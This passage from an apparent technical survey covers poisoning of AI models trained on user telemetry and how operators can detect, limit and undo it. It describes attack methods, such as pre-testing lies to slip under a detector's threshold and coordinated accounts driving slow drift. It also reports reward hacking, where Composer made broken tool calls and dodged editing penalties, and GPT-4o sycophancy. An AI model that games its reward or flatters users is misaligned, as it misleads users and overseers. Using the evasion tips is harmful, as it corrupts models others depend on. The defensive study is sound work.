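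These success rates probably don't carry over to a model that trains on telemetry. CAPTURE protects an assistant's notes, not its weights. It judges one claim about one person, and it has that person's history and can ask them about it. An operator has to judge a shift that thousands of people may have contributed to. Labelled examples also explain much of CAPTURE's success, since a more ordinary model with the same labels held attacks to 15.9%. Operators have no comparable collection of real slow-drift attacks to train on.

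### Conflict with what the model already knows

The most relevant test for weights comes from Metales and Grabenheinrich, whose models learned facts from users' claims. One of their checks held back claims that contradicted what the original model knew. It compared the surprise $s$ of the claimed answer $y$ with that of the model's own answer $\hat{y}$,

$$g = s(y) - s(\hat{y}),$$

and held back a claim if $g$ was at least 6. At that point the claimed answer is about 400 times less probable per word fragment than the model's own.

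This score was fairly good at telling lies about known facts from true facts about invented people, with an AUC of 0.83. It was barely better than guessing at the harder task of telling lies about known facts from real changes to those facts, with an AUC of 0.53. The check held back 77% of the lies, but also 75% of the legitimate updates.

The model's confidence in its own answer, a score that ignores the claim, separated lies from new facts as well as $g$ did. The check was mostly detecting that a claim touched on something the model already knew. An attacker with access to the model could also test lies in advance and submit only those that scored below 6, as about 23% of the lies about known facts did. These were 4.4 times as likely as an average lie to get past both the check and a language model acting as judge.

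The judges had a similar weakness. phi4 rejected 70% of legitimate updates even when it was given a source that confirmed them and instructions stating that the source was correct. An operator who uses a language model to separate suspicious changes from legitimate ones should expect it to reject many genuine updates.

Blocking real updates by mistake can also serve an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a fake drift may be meant to slow a system's adaptation to a real one. A defence that blocks three quarters of real updates slows that adaptation even without an attack.

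### Harmful drift without an attacker

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and look for an attacker when there is none. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes vote for agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

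OpenAI's evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

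OpenAI does not describe an attack, and provenance records would have led an investigator to ordinary people voting honestly. An attacker who wanted a more flattering ChatGPT could have cast the same votes. This case involved a single update, but a reward that slightly favours agreement could have the same effect over hundreds of small ones.

Drift can also start with how an operator computes the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training. In the first, a filter discarded incorrect tool calls, so they earned no reward, while a failed task could earn a negative one. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as negative examples.

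In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask instead of editing remained no matter how rarely Composer edited. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

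A steady fall in the editing rate looks the same on a chart whether users or a flaw in the reward caused it. But a flaw in the reward will usually affect all kinds of users and topics, and it will remain after the operator removes any one group of accounts from the training data.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are presumably much rarer than honest changes, so most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 batches of telemetry contain poison, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones. It then raises about 509 alarms, of which only 9, or 1.8%, are real. At one hour per alarm, one person would need about 13 weeks to investigate them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

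In practice, alarms from a drift detector may be even less related to poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of learning systems that protect networks of connected devices, checked whether such alarms coincided with poisoned records. None did when the attacker flipped labels, and one of 24 did in one of the tests with injected noise. The researchers caution that even an overlap doesn't show that the poison caused the change in performance.

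An operator can improve these odds by deciding where to look. The odds that an alarm is real are

$$\frac{\text{poisoned batches}}{\text{clean batches}} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}.$$

The second fraction is 18 in this example. If one batch in a thousand is poisoned, the odds that the drift is malicious are about 1 to 55. On a topic where one batch in 20 is poisoned, the odds are nearly even. Alarms on small topics where an attacker has something to gain therefore deserve attention first.

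Repeated alarms on the same topic also help identify poisoning. Suppose the 10,000 batches come from 50 updates on each of 200 topics, and all ten poisoned batches concern one topic. A clean topic sets off 2.5 alarms on average, while the poisoned one sets off 11. If the operator investigates only topics with at least nine alarms, there is a 94% chance of investigating the poisoned topic and only about a 14% chance of investigating at least one of the 199 clean ones.

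But this calculation treats false alarms as independent accidents, and a lasting legitimate change can also set off one alarm after another.

If a test based on a second kind of evidence, with the same error rates, checks the 509 flagged batches, about 8 poisoned and 25 clean ones remain. After a third test, about 7 poisoned and 1 clean one remain, but three of the original ten poisoned batches have been missed. The tests have to fail for different reasons. Two statistics computed from the same acceptance rate will usually be wrong together, so the operator needs evidence from a different source.

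### Investigating a suspicious change

In the earlier example of a code editor, the recorded acceptance rate of an insecure suggestion has risen from 20% to 26.4%. Eighty hostile accounts caused the increase, but the operator doesn't know that yet.

The operator should first establish as precisely as possible which behaviour changed, on which topics, for which users and since which checkpoint. Drift tests and checkpoint comparisons can show most of this. If acceptance rose for every library, the operator should start by checking its own recent changes to the reward, the filters or the editor. If it rose only for this suggestion, the cause is more likely to be outside the company, in a new version of the library, a popular tutorial or an attack.

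The strangest records may not be the harmful ones. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight using five stored memories. The memory that makes it send the payment details to an attacker looks routine, while a harmless one looks suspicious. To identify the cause, the researchers neutralise one memory at a time and replay the rest of the task from the same point. They repeat each comparison and take a majority vote because the agent's behaviour is partly random.

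The equivalent for a trained model is to repeat the training without some of the records, preferably with several random seeds. Single votes have too little effect for this test, so the operator must first group the accounts behind the change using the provenance records. If the extra acceptances come from hundreds of unrelated accounts with long histories, a genuine change is more likely, though those people may be passing on planted code. If they come from a cluster of linked accounts, somebody probably coordinated them. Coordination alone doesn't show malice, because the cluster could be a programming class.

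Next, the operator should look for independent evidence in sources that telemetry can't affect, such as the library's release notes or published security warnings. If the rise began two weeks before the new version came out, the new version didn't cause it. A source that supports the change is weak evidence if an attacker could have written it. In the claims experiment, planted sources made this kind of check worse than no check.

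What the accounts do after voting also helps show whether the drift is malicious. A programmer who accepts a suggestion usually wants the code, and Cursor already measures whether edits persist. Accounts that accept the insecure suggestion and delete it a minute later probably accepted it only to vote for it. An attacker can get around this check by keeping the code in a throwaway project, but then each vote takes more work.

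The operator can then retrain the model without the suspected group's votes. If the model stops favouring the insecure suggestion, the group caused the change. If the behaviour hardly changes, the operator has missed some of the accounts or the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the reward. Neither result shows why the group voted as it did.

Finally, the operator can survey users about matters of taste, such as whether they want shorter answers. The sample should be random, not drawn from the suspected group. If 8% of the accounts on a topic are hostile, a random sample of 100 users will include about eight of them, too few to overturn a clear majority. But a survey can't settle the matter on a topic with ten honest users and ten hostile accounts.

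Trusted experts are better judges of safety and correctness than users are. Many users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and many programmers won't notice an insecure setting in code that runs. The experts should compare answers from the old and new checkpoints without knowing which is which. If users want the change and the experts see no harm in it, the operator has good reason to keep it. If most users say they never wanted it, the telemetry didn't reflect their preferences, because of either fraud or a badly designed reward.

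### Judging the change instead of its author

An operator can often decide what the model should do without knowing the intent behind a change. An insecure default is harmful whether it came from a criminal, a careless tutorial or a flawed reward. A useful test is whether the operator would have approved the change if an employee had proposed it. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an undesirable personality, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

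This approach makes most sense when the harm is plain, or when a good imitation has left too little evidence to establish intent. It also suits changes that users openly organise, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents such action as a complement to regulation and to companies' design choices. Collective action is technically very close to an attack, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) names targeted poisoning as its nearest relative in security research.

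Poisoning can have mild effects. In an experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), adding a single song to a random sample of the playlists used for training increased how often an industry-scale music model recommended that song. Recommendations for other users stayed largely the same. Flagging this as poisoning would be correct, but a streaming service might reasonably accept it from a musician's fans.

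The content of a change doesn't always reveal whether it is malicious, however. Suppose a company uses fake accounts to make a coding assistant prefer its library to an equally good competitor. Every recommendation would pass a review, even though the preference came from fraud. Here the operator has to find out whether real users wanted the change.

Intent also affects how the operator should treat the accounts. If the group is malicious, the operator should ban it, discard its other votes and check which other topics it targeted. These steps would punish honest users if the group were a programming class, so the operator needs stronger evidence to ban accounts than to withdraw an insecure suggestion.

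## Limiting damage and recovering when intent is unknown

An operator who can't tell whether a change is malicious can still limit how far a small group can move the model, and can undo a change without proving who caused it. Most of these limits apply to honest users too, so they also slow legitimate learning.

### Caps and clipping

A cap limits how many records from one account can enter an update. Suppose honest users cast 1,000 votes on a topic between updates, with 50 heavy users casting ten each and another 250 casting two each. An attacker with 20 accounts casts ten votes from each, which gives a local poison share of 17%. With a cap of two votes per account, the attacker keeps 40 votes and the honest users keep 600, so the share falls to 6%. In the moving-average model with a filter at three standard deviations, the cap reduces the furthest the attacker can shift the average from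 0.6 to 0.2 standard deviations. It also discards 40% of the honest votes.

With 60 accounts instead of 20, the attacker is back at 0.6, so a cap protects the model only to the extent that accounts are hard to open. A cap would have had no effect on the eighty accounts in the code-editor example, because each voted only once. Applying the cap to groups of linked accounts helps, but it also reduces the influence of honest users who share a network or a payment card.

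Clipping limits the size of a training step rather than the number of records. If a record's gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen length $C$, the operator shrinks it to $C$. The operator can also clip a whole update this way. Clipping stops a few extreme records from dominating, but it also slows the learning of rare, surprising facts, and a hostile vote that looks like any other may pass through unchanged.

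Limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the model can drift over many updates. A year has 1,752 five-hour rounds. If every update has length $C$, the model typically ends up about $42C$ from where it started when the directions are random, and $1{,}752C$ away when they are all the same. Small steps can also be dangerous without taking the model far, as Pang and colleagues' quiet build-up showed.

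### When filters permit rapid poisoning

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) shows when common filters stop an attacker and when they only delay the attack. It studies logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, with the model updated after every record. The attacker knows the filter and all the honest data, and wants to move the model's parameters to a target $\theta^*$.

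One filter rejects any record longer than $R$. In logistic regression this also limits the gradient, so the filter works much like clipping. It always permits rapid poisoning. To get within a distance $\delta$ of the target, the attacker needs only about

$$K = A\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\delta}$$

records, so getting twice as close takes only a fixed number of extra records. The constant $A$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\eta R)$ when $R$ is small. A stricter filter or a smaller update size therefore slows the attack, but a very small $R$ also rejects the honest data.

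The direction of the accepted records matters more than their size. If the filter accepts even very small records that push the current model towards the target, the attacker can repeat them. Under some conditions a filter accepts no such records, and then the attacker can't reach the target with any number of records. The best filter in the study, Slab, measures how far a record lies from its class average, but only along the line between the two class averages. It could block the attack while still accepting 70% to 80% of the honest records. However, it needs clean data to compute the averages, and an attacker's vote for an insecure suggestion looks just like an honest user's vote for it.

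Wang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who supplied 10% of the stream at random positions. Error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of honest records. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in too much poison.

The difficulty of the task also made a large difference. In one constructed task, every honest record contains all the information the model needs, and an attacker who adds one record for every ten honest ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest records. In another, each honest record gives information about only one of 10,000 features, and the same proportion of poison causes errors on at least half of the first million honest records, with probability above 99%. A language model that learns about thousands of small topics is probably closer to the harder task.

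### Waiting before training

The operator can hold new records for, say, 14 days before training on them. If an alarm goes off or the operator bans a fraudulent account in that time, it can discard the records before they affect the weights. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the cumulative sum described earlier takes 38 measurements on average to detect a sudden shift of half a standard deviation. At one measurement per five-hour update, that is about eight days, so the model would typically train on none of the shifted data.

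More of a gradual attack reaches the model before the alarm. In the example of a drift that grows by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the alarm came on day 47, when the model would already have trained on data from the first 33 days. Because the drift was weakest in those days, their data contain only half of the total shift. The operator can still discard the later data, which contain the other half.

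The delay leaves the model two weeks behind on everything, including new library versions. It is particularly awkward for a loop like Cursor's, which needs records from the current model, because the model goes through 67 updates in 14 days. A reasonable compromise is to delay only records that involve sensitive topics or come from new accounts. The delay also hinders attackers who adjust to each checkpoint, since they have to wait two weeks to see the effect of their votes.

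### Trusted data and a fixed reference

Mixing trusted data into every update gives the model something to hold on to that users can't change. A penalty for moving away from a reference checkpoint has a similar purpose. The operator adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

to the training loss, where $w$ stands for the current parameters, $w_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference checkpoint, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty.

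In the moving-average model, the two measures have exactly the same effect. Suppose the attacker supplies 5% of the users' data, the filter allows three standard deviations, and both the trusted data and the reference sit at the old honest average. The attacker's limit is then $0.15/(0.95+\lambda)$.

| Trusted share of the training data | Equivalent penalty $\lambda$ | Attacker's limit, in standard deviations | Share of a legitimate change the model follows |
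|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.158 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.077 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.030 | 20% |

The protection reduces learning by almost exactly as much as it reduces poisoning. It can still be worthwhile if harm begins at a known threshold. If that threshold is 0.1 standard deviations, a trusted share of 50% keeps this attacker's effect below it indefinitely.

In a large model, trusted data mainly protect the topics they cover, so an operator worried about an obscure library needs trusted examples about that library. A penalty on changing the parameters also protects topics nobody thought of, but it limits legitimate updates on every topic.

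A penalty on model drift has to be measured from a fixed reference. If it is measured from the previous checkpoint, it disappears whenever the model stops moving, so the attacker can eventually move the model as far as they could without the penalty, though it takes longer.

Hu and Duan tested both approaches on image classifiers. The iCaRL method, which mixes stored clean examples into each round, held up better than EWC, which penalises changes to the previous model, when the attacker shifted the data in 10 of 100 rounds. When the poison was frequent but had no consistent direction, iCaRL did significantly worse. Hu and Duan explain that without a penalty, the model was more sensitive to noise aimed at its weak points.

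They also designed a better penalty for this kind of frequent, bounded attack that does not shift the average. The model in round $t$ minimises

$$\text{loss on the new data} + \tfrac12 (w-w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}),$$

where the matrix $H_t$ determines how strongly the model resists change in each direction. The attacker has a limited budget $M$ per round and does the most damage by putting the noise where the model is most sensitive. The defender assumes that this happens in every round, and chooses $H_t$ to make the worst case as mild as possible. In the case that Hu and Duan solve exactly, the answer is to tailor the penalty to a "protected set" of directions on which the attacker would spend most of the budget.

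Hu and Duan compare a new penalty with an earlier one. Under the earlier penalty, the attack's contribution to the error bound after $T$ rounds is the largest value of $M/(T\gamma_j)$ over all directions $j$, where $\gamma_j$ measures how much information one round of data contains about direction $j$. A single direction with a hundredth of the usual information therefore makes this term a hundred times larger. The new penalty spreads the risk over the protected directions, so one weak direction no longer dominates. They prove the improvement for a special linear case, and in their CIFAR-100 experiment the new penalty also reduced the loss of accuracy.

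The method requires estimates of the loss's curvature, which take a lot of computation for a large network. It also penalises distance from the previous model, so it can't limit how far a steady drift goes.

### Keeping changeable facts outside the weights

Facts that change often, such as prices, opening hours and library versions, don't have to be in the weights. The operator can keep them in a searchable store and have the software look them up when someone asks, as it does with an agent's notes. An entry can then be corrected or deleted with one edit and no training.

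The store needs its own protection, because anyone who can edit it can immediately change the answers. It also adds a search to each request, and the model may ignore an entry that contradicts what it learned earlier. Most importantly, the store works for facts but much less well for habits. It can record which version of a library is current, but a coding assistant's general tendency to write functions a certain way comes from its weights.

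### A guarantee for majority votes

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents BBoxER, a training method with a mathematical limit on poisoning. BBoxER makes a random change to the model and compares the result with the best version so far. In the simplest case, users vote for one of the two versions, and the method uses only the outcome of the vote. It never computes gradients from individual records, so each such comparison passes just one bit of information from the users to the model.

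Let $b$ be the number of comparisons, $s$ the number of independent votes in each, and $m$ the number of votes that the attacker can change in each. The published bound on the probability that the attacker changes the final model is

$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

An attacker's $m$ votes can change a result only if the honest vote is within about $m$ votes of a tie. Such close results are rare when many users vote, even if users like both versions equally. Labiad and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs about $\sqrt{s}/b$ votes per comparison to have a significant effect.

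With a million votes per comparison, 100 comparisons and 10 hostile votes in each, the bound is

$$100\times\frac{21}{\sqrt{2\pi\times 1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.84.$$

The guarantee is weak because it allows up to an 84% chance that the attacker changes the model. The correct bound is weaker still, since the published constant is too small by a factor of two. Two users who each vote at random tie half the time, but the lemma behind the theorem limits the probability of a tie to 0.28. Doubling the bound corrects the error, but the bound in the example then exceeds 1 and no longer provides any guarantee.

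The bound assumes the worst case, in which users are evenly split every time, so it doesn't show that ten votes are enough to control the model. If 51% of a million users prefer one version, the attacker has to change about 10,000 votes to reverse the result. Changing the final model also isn't the same as steering it towards a chosen target.

The number of votes an attacker needs grows with the square root of $s$, so the share of the vote they need shrinks as the service grows. The guarantee also runs out over time. In the example, the corrected bound is 1.7% for a single comparison but passes 100% after 60 comparisons, which takes less than two weeks at one comparison every five hours.

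Learning from one bit per comparison is also slow. Five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning improved a Llama model's score on school mathematics by 7.9%, while BBoxER improved it by 2.0% after 300 comparisons and 3.9% after 1,200. These comparisons used the model's accuracy on the training problems rather than users' votes. The bound does not apply to ordinary gradient training or to the policy-gradient method that Cursor uses.

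### A guarantee that holds over many updates

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive a bound on the average harm over an unlimited number of updates. Each record is hostile with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker sees the parameters $\theta$ after every update and can respond with any record $z$ from an allowed set. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm the model does with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda(\theta)$ that the defender chooses, the long-run average harm is at most

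$$B = \sup_{\theta,\,z}\; \bigl\{E[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\bigr\}.$$

The function $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty above) works like the balance of a savings account. The expected harm in any one update is at most $B$ plus any withdrawal or minus any deposit. Over many updates, the deposits and withdrawals cancel except for the difference between the first and last balances, so the average expected harm can't stay above $B$.

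For the moving average, suppose honest records are all 0, hostile ones lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the harm is the distance $|\theta|$ from 0. Choosing $\lambda(\theta)=|\theta|/\eta$ gives $B=\varepsilon R$. With a 5% poison share and $R=3$, the average displacement is at most 0.15, no matter how the attacker adapts or how long the attack lasts. A filter that stays centred on a trusted reference has the same limit.

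Operators can also use such a bound to choose training settings. Bose and colleagues minimised the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the bound to pick the learning rate and the strength of a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with poison shares from 1% to 5%, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. Putting more weight on the bound makes the model safer but worse on clean data.

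Bose and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer. This is close to learning from ratings, but they trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They leave deep learning to future work, so there is still no comparable guarantee for a language model that updates all its weights. The theory also assumes that the distribution of honest data stays the same. A low average can still include short periods of serious harm.

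### Rolling back and replaying

When limits have failed, or the investigation has identified a suspect group but not its motive, the operator should first stop updates, because each round may add more of the same data. Users can keep using the current model if the problem is minor. If it is dangerous, the operator should switch to an older checkpoint immediately and work out the details later.

Next, the operator has to choose a checkpoint from before the first suspect data entered training. Provenance records give the best date, because they show when the suspect accounts first contributed. The alarm may come long after the attack began, so its date is a poor guide. Hu and Duan's detector undoes two updates when it finds an attack, which is ten hours of training if the model updates every five hours. If the attack began 60 days before the alarm, the operator would have to undo 288 updates.

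If the attack began 60 days before the alarm and the operator keeps checkpoints for only 30 days, no clean checkpoint remains. In the moving-average example with a 5% poison share and $\eta=0.01$, the model has moved 94% of the way to the attacker's limit after 60 days. The oldest stored checkpoint, from day 30, is 75% of the way there, so rolling back to it would remove only about a fifth of the damage.

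Keeping fewer checkpoints for longer solves most of this problem. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes. Storing all 288 from 60 days takes 58 terabytes, while storing one a week for a year takes about 10. With weekly checkpoints, the operator may have to roll back as much as seven days further than necessary. The operator should also permanently keep the last checkpoint made before training on telemetry began.

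Rollback alone would also discard 60 days of learning from honest data. To recover it, the operator trains the old checkpoint on the data accepted since then, leaving out the suspect group's contributions. As with any rerun, the result is an approximation. If the suspects turn out to be innocent, the model has lost only their contributions. An operator who has deleted the requests and answers can return to an old model but can't bring it up to date.

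The operator then compares the new checkpoint with the old checkpoint and the suspect model on the affected topic. The unwanted behaviour should be gone, and legitimate changes, such as the names of new library functions, should remain. If the behaviour returns during the replay, the operator has probably missed some of the accounts and should not release the model. Once the tests pass, updates can resume. The attacker may still have other accounts, so a lower cap and a longer waiting period on that topic make sense at first. The monitors also need a baseline from before the suspect data.

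### Finding the records behind the damage

Sometimes the operator has found a harmful answer but has no suspect group. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for tracing a single wrong answer to the training data responsible. The method clusters the training data by its effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model approximately forget one cluster. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the method rules out that cluster. It repeats this with ever smaller sets until only the poison remains.

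In a test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, which means it was confident in that answer. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, and forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91. Across all the attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the records the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A method that estimated the influence of each record separately scored below 69% on both measures in one test. Poisoned records have their effect as a group, so testing groups works better, as it did with votes in the code editor.

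These attacks caused a definite error on a particular input. A slow drift may only make an insecure answer somewhat more common, and it's unclear how well Shan and colleagues' method would work then. The method also needs all the training data and the exact input that produced the error.

Later work traces sources instead of individual records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, store models and device updates from selected training rounds, then use them to find the devices behind a wrong answer. They report accurate results on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to the method. In the paper's 2024 version, they found that Shan and colleagues' method performed worse when the training data were unbalanced. Telemetry is usually very unbalanced, because a few popular topics account for most requests.

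### Whether removal restores the model

Even a good search may miss some poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch, normally the best way to remove data, fails if the remaining poison teaches the model the same backdoor again. Partial removal may work better against a gradual drift. In the code-editor example, leaving out half of the hostile votes brought the acceptance rate back below the 25% threshold.

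Schoepf and Foster instead use unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of certain data without full retraining. Their method needs only some of the poisoned examples. Unlearning with it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

Unlearning is unreliable even when the operator knows exactly which records are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) compared several methods and found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), none of the methods fully repaired an image classifier after an attacker changed some of its training labels.

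*Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users contribute data designed to slow down unlearning and then ask the operator to delete it. An operator with a clean checkpoint and complete records is therefore usually better off replaying training than repairing the current model.
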